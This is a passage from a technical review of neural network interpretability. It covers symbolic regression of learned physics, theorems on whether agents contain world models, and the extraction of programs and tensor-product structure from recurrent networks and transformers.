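| 7 | 4.9 × t × t + 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.01 |

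The score is the drop in the logarithm of the error for each added symbol:

score = ln(previous error / error) / (complexity − previous complexity).

The third formula's score is ln(4.3/0.100)/2 = 1.88. PySR picks the formula with the highest score, which here is the correct law. The last formula is slightly more accurate, but only because its extra constant fits the measurement errors.

A low error does not prove that a formula is right. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) gives the example of a polynomial that fits an exponential law almost perfectly over a narrow range. Exact symbolic regression is also computationally hard in general, so the search may miss formulas better than those on the front. The same kind of search works with Boolean and integer formulas, and a later section uses this to turn state machines into programs.

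### Forces inside a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, applied symbolic regression to networks that had learned how particles move. Their data were simulations of four or eight particles that attracted or repelled each other under known laws. They used a graph network, which computes each particle's acceleration in three steps:

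1. For every pair of particles, a small network, the message function, turns their properties into a vector called a message.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages that a particle receives.
3. A second small network, the node function, turns that sum and the particle's own properties into an acceleration.

This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the training data contained only accelerations, and each message had 100 components, so the network could encode the interactions in an unreadable form. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added the average size of the message components to the loss. This L1 penalty pushes most components towards zero. In another version, called the bottleneck, they gave each message only as many components as the space had dimensions.

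They then checked whether the most active message components were linear combinations of the true force components. An R² of 1 means they were, and an R² of 0 means the forces explained none of the variation in the messages. The table shows the results for two-dimensional simulations.

| Force | No constraint | Bottleneck | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
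| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

A network might represent a force of (3, 4) as the message (7, −1), whose components are the sum and the difference of the force's components. Such combinations can arise because messages are added together, just as forces are. If mass is ignored and the network predicts perfectly, the node function must turn the message from a single other particle into the force that particle exerts. When there are several other particles, it must turn the sum of their messages into the sum of their forces. Applying the function to the summed messages must therefore give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results, so the function is linear. If messages and forces have the same number of components, the function can also be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of a force.

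The last step was to run symbolic regression on the strongest message component. For gravity in three dimensions, it found

message = m₂ × (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) / r³,

where m₂ is the mass of the other particle, Δx and Δy are the distances along two axes, and r is the total distance. Since Δx/r only gives a direction, dividing by r³ leaves the inverse-square law. The mass of the receiving particle is missing. As Tan and colleagues explain, the messages can hold accelerations instead of forces, and a particle's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity.

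Recording the inputs and outputs of each function in the trained network lets one search for the two formulas separately instead of trying every pair, as the first section described. With a billion candidates for each function, this reduces the number of trials from 10¹⁸ to two billion. At a million trials per second, the search takes about half an hour instead of 32,000 years.

### A formula for dark matter

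Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Their data came from one simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. The L1 penalty left a single informative message component, from which they obtained

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇).

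Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Heavier and nearer neighbours count for more. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. The older formula has only three constants and adds the masses of all neighbours within a fixed radius, whatever their distance, so some of the gain may come from the new formula's greater flexibility.

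To test generalisation, they removed the 20% of halos with the highest densities, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula within its training range, but outside that range the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's hardly rose. The formula is therefore more accurate for dense halos, but it doesn't describe well what the network does with them.

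### What SymTorch adds

SymTorch applies this procedure to any component of a PyTorch network. Tan and colleagues used it to repeat the particle experiments with a new pruning method, which starts with 100 message components and gradually switches off those that vary least. They tested four forces with two message components each, for a total of eight cases. With pruning, symbolic regression found the correct form in all eight, although some formulas lacked a term or had a small extra constant. It also succeeded in all eight with the bottleneck, in six with the L1 penalty and in four with the unconstrained network. The unconstrained network predicted accelerations about as well as the pruned one, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that its messages were harder to read.

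The choice between formulas can be close. On the front for gravity in one of these experiments, PySR chose a formula of complexity 18 that has the correct form and scored 0.35. A formula of complexity 16, which gives Δx and Δy equal weight and has twice the error, scored 0.34.

Tan and colleagues also extracted solutions to differential equations from physics-informed networks. The loss of such a network includes a penalty for violating a known equation, so the equation is a supervision target, like S in the term μ · D. Each network trained on only ten data points. SymTorch then queried the networks at 5,000 points and searched for formulas.

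| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading along a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave on a string | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped spring | about e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two are almost exact, and the third lacks the small shift of 0.10. In each case, the researchers supplied the differential equation and the search found its solution, which is useful but different from discovering the law.

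The Lorenz experiment described earlier came closer to discovery, because the network received ten measurements, each a random mixture of the three Lorenz variables, and had to find three suitable coordinates on its own. The recovered formulas trace the familiar two-lobed shape but look quite different from the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the coordinates, which are an arbitrary mixture of the original ones, and partly to the network's imperfect model of the dynamics. The coordinates can't explain the whole difference, because two of the three recovered formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two together, even when rewritten in linear mixtures of the original variables.

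### Local formulas and language models

When no single formula fits a whole network, one may still fit its behaviour near a particular input. LIME, a widely used method, does this with a linear formula. SLIME, which is part of SymTorch, uses symbolic regression, so it can capture curves. Tan and colleagues compared the two on eight data sets and report that SLIME was consistently more faithful to the network. On the two data sets that involved predicting a number, SLIME was better at all ten points they tested. However, R² was below zero at four of those points for SLIME and nine for LIME, which means that always predicting the neighbourhood's average would have been more accurate there.

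SymTorch has told researchers less about language models so far. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to do simple arithmetic and ran symbolic regression on its answers. For the product of two three-digit numbers, PySR chose

x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

The correct formula, x₀x₁, was also on the front, but the longer one had a better score. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors. The model seems unlikely to compute the sine of a three-digit number, and the sine term may just fit some scattered mistakes. Testing the term on new multiplication problems would show whether it predicts other mistakes.

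They also replaced parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small language model, with formulas. Each of its 28 layers contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one vector at a time. They compressed an MLP's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted a formula to each of the 8 output numbers. Replacing four MLPs made the model 9.8% faster and cut its memory use by 10.7%, but raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to three points. Compressing the vectors but keeping the original MLPs did at least as much damage, so the damage came from the compression rather than the formulas. The formulas save computing time but explain little, because each of their 32 inputs mixes many of the model's internal values and has no obvious meaning.

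Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the search space grows rapidly with the number of inputs, and that a network may spread one function over several components, so that no single component yields a meaningful formula. Neither problem arose in the particle networks, because their designers gave them separate parts for the interactions and the motion.

### What a competent agent must have learned

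An ordinary network has no such parts, but it may still need some model of its environment to perform well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents that can achieve a wide range of goals do need one.

By a world model, they mean an estimate of the probability P that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. They make the following assumptions:

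- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

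One can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The calculation estimates a probability from how the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent's goal is to win a bet on how often the door opens in 100 presses, and its first action must commit it to either "at most r times" or "more than r times". If the true probability is 30%, an ideal agent bets on "more than r" for every r up to 29 and on "at most r" from 30 onwards. The value of r at which it switches therefore gives an estimate of the probability. More presses make the estimate more precise but also make the goal longer, which is why the error depends on n.

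For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), it is about 0.22 and 0.022 for the same values of n. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned much if it can pursue very long goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible.

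Richens and colleagues show, however, that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, much as the theorem predicts for agents that meet the assumption.

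The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only fully observable environments, a condition that two later papers relax. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also allows agents that choose partly at random, and proves that less general agents already contain enough information. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that one can restart the environment to return the agent to the same situation and query it again.

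### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions of the planets and their sun. The model predicted the next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

They then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². They trained it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next, they trained it to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran PySR on its answers. They repeated the regression on five random samples and got five different laws, none of them sensible, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r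 + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

As a control, they replaced the transformer with a very simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the regression itself could find the law.

The control had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could not infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the regression again found a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The test on our own solar system also avoids this problem, because they scaled the forces so the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass.

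The strange formulas are weaker evidence about what the transformer does instead. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the answers of one fine-tuned network. It is at least as likely that no short formula fits the network's answers, and that PySR returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample best.

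### Two meanings of "world model"

The two results are compatible because they apply different standards to different systems. The theorem is about agents that choose actions to reach distant goals, which the orbit transformer does not do. Richens and colleagues also count any accurate estimate of what happens next as a world model, even an enormous table of probabilities. By that standard, the transformer has an excellent model of planetary motion, since its predictions are almost always right. Vafa and colleagues further require the network to handle new tasks as if it worked from the masses, positions and velocities that determine the motion. A table of past orbits would not enable it to do this.

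A network trained only on orbits can learn to predict them without learning the forces that produce them. Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses is likewise enough to predict their positions, but it doesn't give the forces. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves but had lost some other information about the board.

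### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the transformer's failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own vector, with random initial values. The network therefore had to learn from the data that neighbouring intervals are close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an R² of 0.86. Because the force depends on distance, a network that can't determine distances accurately is unlikely to compute it correctly.

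Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the network reused its own predictions as inputs, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to predict from imperfect positions. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than intervals at every amount of data they tested.

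The network still did not represent forces precisely. That depended on how many past positions it could see.

| Positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network can use Newton's laws to predict a planet's next position from its last two. If a coordinate was 10 and is now 12, it would next be 14 without any force, and an acceleration of −1 changes this to 13. The network therefore needs the acceleration due to gravity, which depends on the current position. With 100 positions, it can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

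This reply is narrow in scope because the sun's mass was always the same in Liu and colleagues' simulations. It varied in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, so their network would have needed at least three positions, rather than two, to infer the strength of the sun's pull and determine the next position. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which can find information that a network does not use. They acknowledge that researchers must know in advance what to probe for, and suggest adding symbolic regression to turn the network's representations into explicit laws.

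The networks given more positions as input also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have recovered Kepler's ellipses. To recover Newton's forces, researchers had to limit how many positions the network received, much as Cranmer and colleagues had to restrict the messages.

Other work from 2026 shows that it can be just as hard to judge from a network's mistakes whether it has learned a law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video-generating models learn physical laws to varying degrees, and that a model which has learned a law may still produce a wrong video because it started from the wrong state, such as a wrong speed for a moving object. Conversely, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*,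 describe models that generate movements which look plausible individually but, taken together, have the wrong distribution of a quantity such as energy or distance travelled. They trace this to small errors that all push the quantity in the same direction. For example, random wobbles in a path nearly always make it longer.

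## Programs recovered from recurrent networks and transformers

An equation is enough to describe a law that can be calculated in one step, such as the force between two planets. A program with variables and repeated steps better describes networks that process sequences, because they often have to store earlier inputs or compare distant ones. Researchers have recovered short programs from small recurrent networks and, in 2026, from small transformers.

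### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network on a task and then turns it into Python code automatically. The network keeps a state vector h and updates it with each input x:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), with output yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

In binary addition, for example, the network receives two ten-bit numbers, one pair of bits at a time from the right, and has to output the bits of their sum. MIPS handles this task as follows:

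1. **Train a small network.** MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples. For addition, two numbers are enough for the state vector.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, because one can rotate or stretch the state vector and undo the change wherever the network uses it. MIPS uses this freedom to bring the weights into a standard form with many zeros, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
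3. **Turn the states into bits.** The recorded state vectors form four tight clusters, as many as there are combinations of two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.
4. **Fit formulas.** The functions f and g are now small tables of bits, and symbolic regression looks for a short formula for each.
5. **Write the program.** MIPS inserts the formulas into a template that loops over the input.

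The resulting program keeps two bits, the latest output and a carry. If s and t are the next bits of the two numbers, then

- the output is 1 if an odd number of s, t and the old carry are 1;
- the new carry is 1 if s + t + old carry is more than 1.

This is the ordinary school method of addition, in base two. The rule for the carry is the majority function from the first section. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the program does this:

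| Step | s, t | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Written with the last output first, the result is 100, which is 4 in binary.

In other tasks, the states represent integers. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite them as 0.2 + 1.5k and keep only k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. Unlike a finite automaton, a program can keep a running total in a single variable. The program that MIPS found for computing this total starts its variable at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. The program is correct, but the 884 is a by-product of how the network encoded the total.

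### What MIPS could and could not extract

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had left out tasks that their networks could not learn, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. They describe two main causes:

- **Noise.** The states nearly form a grid of integers, but a few entries in the resulting table are wrong. A person could often still guess the formula, but the search looks for one that fits every entry.
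- **Continuous quantities.** Some networks store information in numbers that vary smoothly, so there are no clusters to find. This happened when the task was to report the most frequent integer so far.

MIPS also failed on balanced brackets, the language for which L* kept producing larger automata. It solved addition in base two but not in bases three to seven. The search over cluster assignments would become a problem in larger networks, since two bits allow 24 assignments, three allow 40,320 and four allow about 21 trillion.

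GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is now only of historical interest, because language models have become far better at writing code. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and lists of only ten elements to work from, while each network trained on tens of millions of examples.

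The motive for MIPS was safety. Michaud and colleagues point out that people have an incentive to deploy networks they don't understand, and hope that automatic extraction will eventually help to produce AI systems with proofs of safety. As a demonstration, they translated the addition program into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it always gives the correct sum. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the code they verified handles only ten bits. A computer could also have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers. A proof would be more useful for numbers of any length, because testing can't cover every case.

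### A programming language for transformers

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the sequence and updates all of them in each layer, rather than carrying a state from one symbol to the next as a recurrent network does. In each layer, attention heads first bring information from other positions into each vector, and an MLP then transforms each vector separately.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, convert small transformers into D-RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, which hold the token (the symbol) at each position and the position's number. It has four main operations:

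- **Select** gives a score to each pair of positions. The score is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are variables and A is a table of numbers. If A has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is high when q at position i equals k at position s.
- **Aggregate** turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable over position i and all earlier positions. The weight of position s is e^score(i, s) divided by the sum of the same expression over all those positions.
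- **Element-wise operations** apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP does.
- **Project** turns a variable into a score for each possible next token. The program adds up these scores and predicts the token with the highest total.

### An exact translation with millions of lines

Huang and colleagues prove that they can exactly translate a transformer into D-RASP, under one assumption. The first layer's input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it expands into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a separate select. The head's output likewise splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. The next layer therefore has more variables to combine, and the same expansion applies to every layer.

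The translation assumes that a fixed constant can replace the standard deviation in layer normalisation without noticeably changing the network's answers. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector, so the result no longer splits into separate contributions from tokens and positions.

The number of lines grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has four heads, and each head adds its own average of every existing variable, the number of variables grows fivefold. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into one function per variable, which doubles the number again. The two initial variables become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads compares 2,000 variables with 2,000 others, which takes 16 million selects in total. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

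To shorten it, they attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces whatever passes through the connection with a learned constant. Training minimises the difference between the outputs of the original and pruned networks, plus λ times the number of open connections. This is the formula for explanation from the first section, with a graded measure of disagreement. Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs and splits only those that remain into finer paths, which avoids writing out 16 million lines.

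The last stage replaces each remaining table or function, where possible, with a simple pattern from a library, such as "same token" or "one position earlier". In the published programs, this worked for 34% of selects, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP functions. For the rest, a person has to study a simplified table or a set of sample inputs and outputs.

### Three short programs

One of the tasks was to find the most frequent character in a string. The extracted program has three lines, which amount to this:

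1. Average the token variable over all positions, with equal weights.
2. Use each token's share as its score.
3. Predict the token with the highest score.

For the string "bacb", with a marker at each end, the shares are 1/3 for b and 1/6 for each other symbol, so the program outputs b. Huang and colleagues obtained equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, and from the four-layer network, whose full translation has over 16 million.

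A second program copies a string with no repeated tokens. At each position, it first stores the preceding token alongside the position's own token. It then finds a position whose stored preceding token matches the current token, and outputs that position's own token. For example, if the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the copy so far is 14, 23, the current token is 23. The program outputs 6 because 6 follows 23 in the string. Special rules for the markers start the copy with the first token and end it after the last.

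Researchers had already found this two-step pattern, the induction head, in real language models. The pattern needs distinct tokens. If 23 occurred twice in the string, the program would find two matches, and nothing would determine which one to continue from.

A third program handles brackets nested up to four deep. An average gives the share of opening brackets but not their number, and the share alone can't show how many are still open. The program gets around this with the marker at the start of the string. There is exactly one such marker, so its share is one divided by the number of positions. Another opening bracket is allowed if

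share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers.

Multiplying both sides by the number of positions shows that this means fewer than four brackets are open.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

Theorists had conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If that is because the network has learned such a program, the program should be extractable. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they kept at least the network that did best on long inputs. They counted an extraction as successful if the program's fidelity was at least 90%. The program matched the network on an input only if both made the same prediction at every position that counts towards the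 answer.

| Type of task | Did the network handle longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and copying strings with repeated tokens.

The pattern supports the conjecture, but limits of the method may explain some of the failures. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in all five formal languages where a network generalised but the method failed. In one of these languages, brackets nested up to three deep, the network was right on every test, and the method succeeded when the nesting limit was two, four or twelve.

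Generalisation and program recovery are also less closely linked across repeated training runs. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised to the longest inputs and 56 yielded programs, but at least three generalised without yielding a program, and at least three yielded a program without generalising to the longest inputs.

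Programs are harder to extract from networks that fail on long inputs, because the program must also reproduce their erratic answers on those inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but much worse on the longest inputs, and repeated the first stage of extraction on short inputs only. This stage now worked for three of the six. The erratic answers thus explain some of the failures, but the other three networks seem to use complicated methods even on the short inputs they get right.

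Huang and colleagues call a program causally faithful when it passes the 90% threshold, but the score compares only outputs, and they did not compare the network and program under matching interventions. Two observations give some further reason to think these programs describe the mechanism. Every line comes from particular parts of the network, unlike the questions in a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs. Pruning the same network repeatedly with different penalties also gave similar results. For 17 of 21 networks, every sufficiently accurate result contained, or was contained in, the published one.

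The line counts understate the programs' complexity because one line can hold a large table. The number-sorting program repeatedly finds the smallest number above the last one it wrote, which is easy to understand. But its select operation uses a table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or over 22,000 entries.

### Transformers trained to be programs

Extraction is easier if the network can only learn programs in the first place. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer in three ways:

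- Each variable has its own section of the vector, so different pieces of information never mix.
- Each attention head uses a table that pairs every value of one variable with a single value of another. It then copies from the closest matching position or counts the matches.
- Each MLP is a lookup table with a small number of input variables.

Choices such as which variable a head reads are discrete, so they have no useful gradient. During training, the network therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options, and the weight gradually shifts onto a single option. The trained network then converts directly into an equivalent Python program. The structure is built into the network, whereas Huang and colleagues start from ordinary transformers and accept an approximate match.

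The Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven small algorithmic tasks. They also scored higher than a standard transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, with an F1 score of 76.1 against 70.5. But they were much worse than standard transformers on longer inputs, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

The exact code was not always simple. A program for sorting up to eight symbols was about 300 lines long and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one attention head checked for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman, Wettig and Chen could write perfect programs for many of the tasks by hand, so they mainly blame the training method rather than the restrictions.

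Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such programs and scored complete answers as well as single tokens. On ranking symbols by frequency, the best program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. On adding one- or two-digit numbers, it got 75% of tokens right and 3% of complete answers.

Making the choices discrete could also reduce accuracy. At one point in training, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of its additions right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2% right.

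Their most instructive case was a program that counts how often each symbol occurs in its input. It made no mistakes on the sampled test set, but a formal solver found that it answered 6 when the input was seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors (about one in 8,000), all on inputs where a symbol occurred six or seven times.

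Reading the program, which was not itself a supervision target, showed that the training data lacked examples with high counts. Five networks retrained with such examples added were right on every input.

The same approach worked less well on the programs that rank symbols by frequency, each of which has over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could trace individual wrong answers to their causes, such as a correct count that raised the score of the wrong symbol, but they did not work out the whole algorithm. Size also limited the solver. On a related counting task, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and had not finished those of length eight after eight hours.

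### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The program and the network both make errors like the one with seven copies of 4, because the two are equivalent. When an extraction is only approximate, the program may also differ from the network on untested inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, whose simplified bracket-matching networks failed in this way, found the same problem in transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the transformers on Java functions, then simplified the vectors that an attention head uses for matching, one head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

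The gap was larger for predictions that depend on an exact match, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which performs the same operation as the program for copying strings.

Such gaps arise partly because these simplifications keep whatever varies most in a network's vectors, which may not be what matters most on new inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its vectors varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than guessing on the hard one. It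 needed at least four directions to beat guessing on the hard feature.

The longer inputs in the D-RASP experiments address part of this problem. A program that matched a network only on short strings would probably not have reached 90% fidelity on lengths up to 150. However, Huang and colleagues also extracted the programs using inputs of up to 150 tokens, including the lengths of 51 to 150 that the networks had not been trained on. A stricter test would extract each program from strings of up to 50 tokens and compare it with the network on longer ones. It could also include unusual strings, since random samples can miss rare errors, as they did in the counting task.

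### The distance to language models

Each of these networks learned a single, precisely defined task. A language model learns grammar, facts and many skills at once, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe all of that. They suggest looking for programs that describe how a language model performs particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads are encouraging because they work in language models much as they do in the copying program.

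Even that would require changes to the method. It applies to transformers that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 did in 2019, but most current models encode position differently. Layer normalisation made the method fail even on five small networks that generalised well. However, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models work without layer normalisation's varying scale, with little loss of performance.

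Size is another obstacle. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and by the same count as before, its full translation would have more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but it produces a readable program only if a small part of the network is enough for the task. A language model's large vocabulary also makes each line harder to read. With 50,000 tokens, a table comparing every token with every other has 2.5 billion entries, so a person could understand it only if it followed a simple pattern such as "same token".

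## Role-and-filler structure in the representations of language models

The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from transformers store tokens and positions in separate variables. The transformer's own vectors aren't labeled as tokens or positions, and a single vector may have to encode both the words of a sentence and their arrangement.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network encodes a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. If "cats" is (1, 0), "chase" is (0, 1) and "dogs" is (2, 2), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (3, 3), because the order of addition makes no difference. Encoded this way, "4 − 7" and "7 − 4" would also have the same vector. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network records which item fills which position.

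One solution is to give every combination its own vector, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". With 50,000 words and 20 positions, that would take a million vectors. Nothing the network learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects.

### Multiplying words by positions

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "subject". Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table containing each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r. The code for the whole structure is

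W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum of the tables. The example above now needs 50,020 vectors instead of a million.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the formula with pairs of letters. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Without W and b, the codes are

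- CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)
- AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

We find the first letter of CA by multiplying the code by (1, 0) entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, or C. This kind of reading, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

W and b can make the code unreadable to a person without losing any of this. Suppose W turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), and b adds (0, 5). CA is now (4, 7) and AC is (4, 3). Changing the first letter from C to B still changes the code by (−1, −1), whatever the second letter is. An arbitrary network may not have such regularities, so the formula may not fit it.

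### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues test whether a network's vectors have this form with a method called DISCOVER, which *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) first applied to recurrent networks:

1. Record the vectors that a trained network produces for many inputs.
2. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every item in an input.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's outputs are as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
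4. On new inputs, replace the network's vectors with the formula's, and count how often the rest of the network still gives the correct answer.

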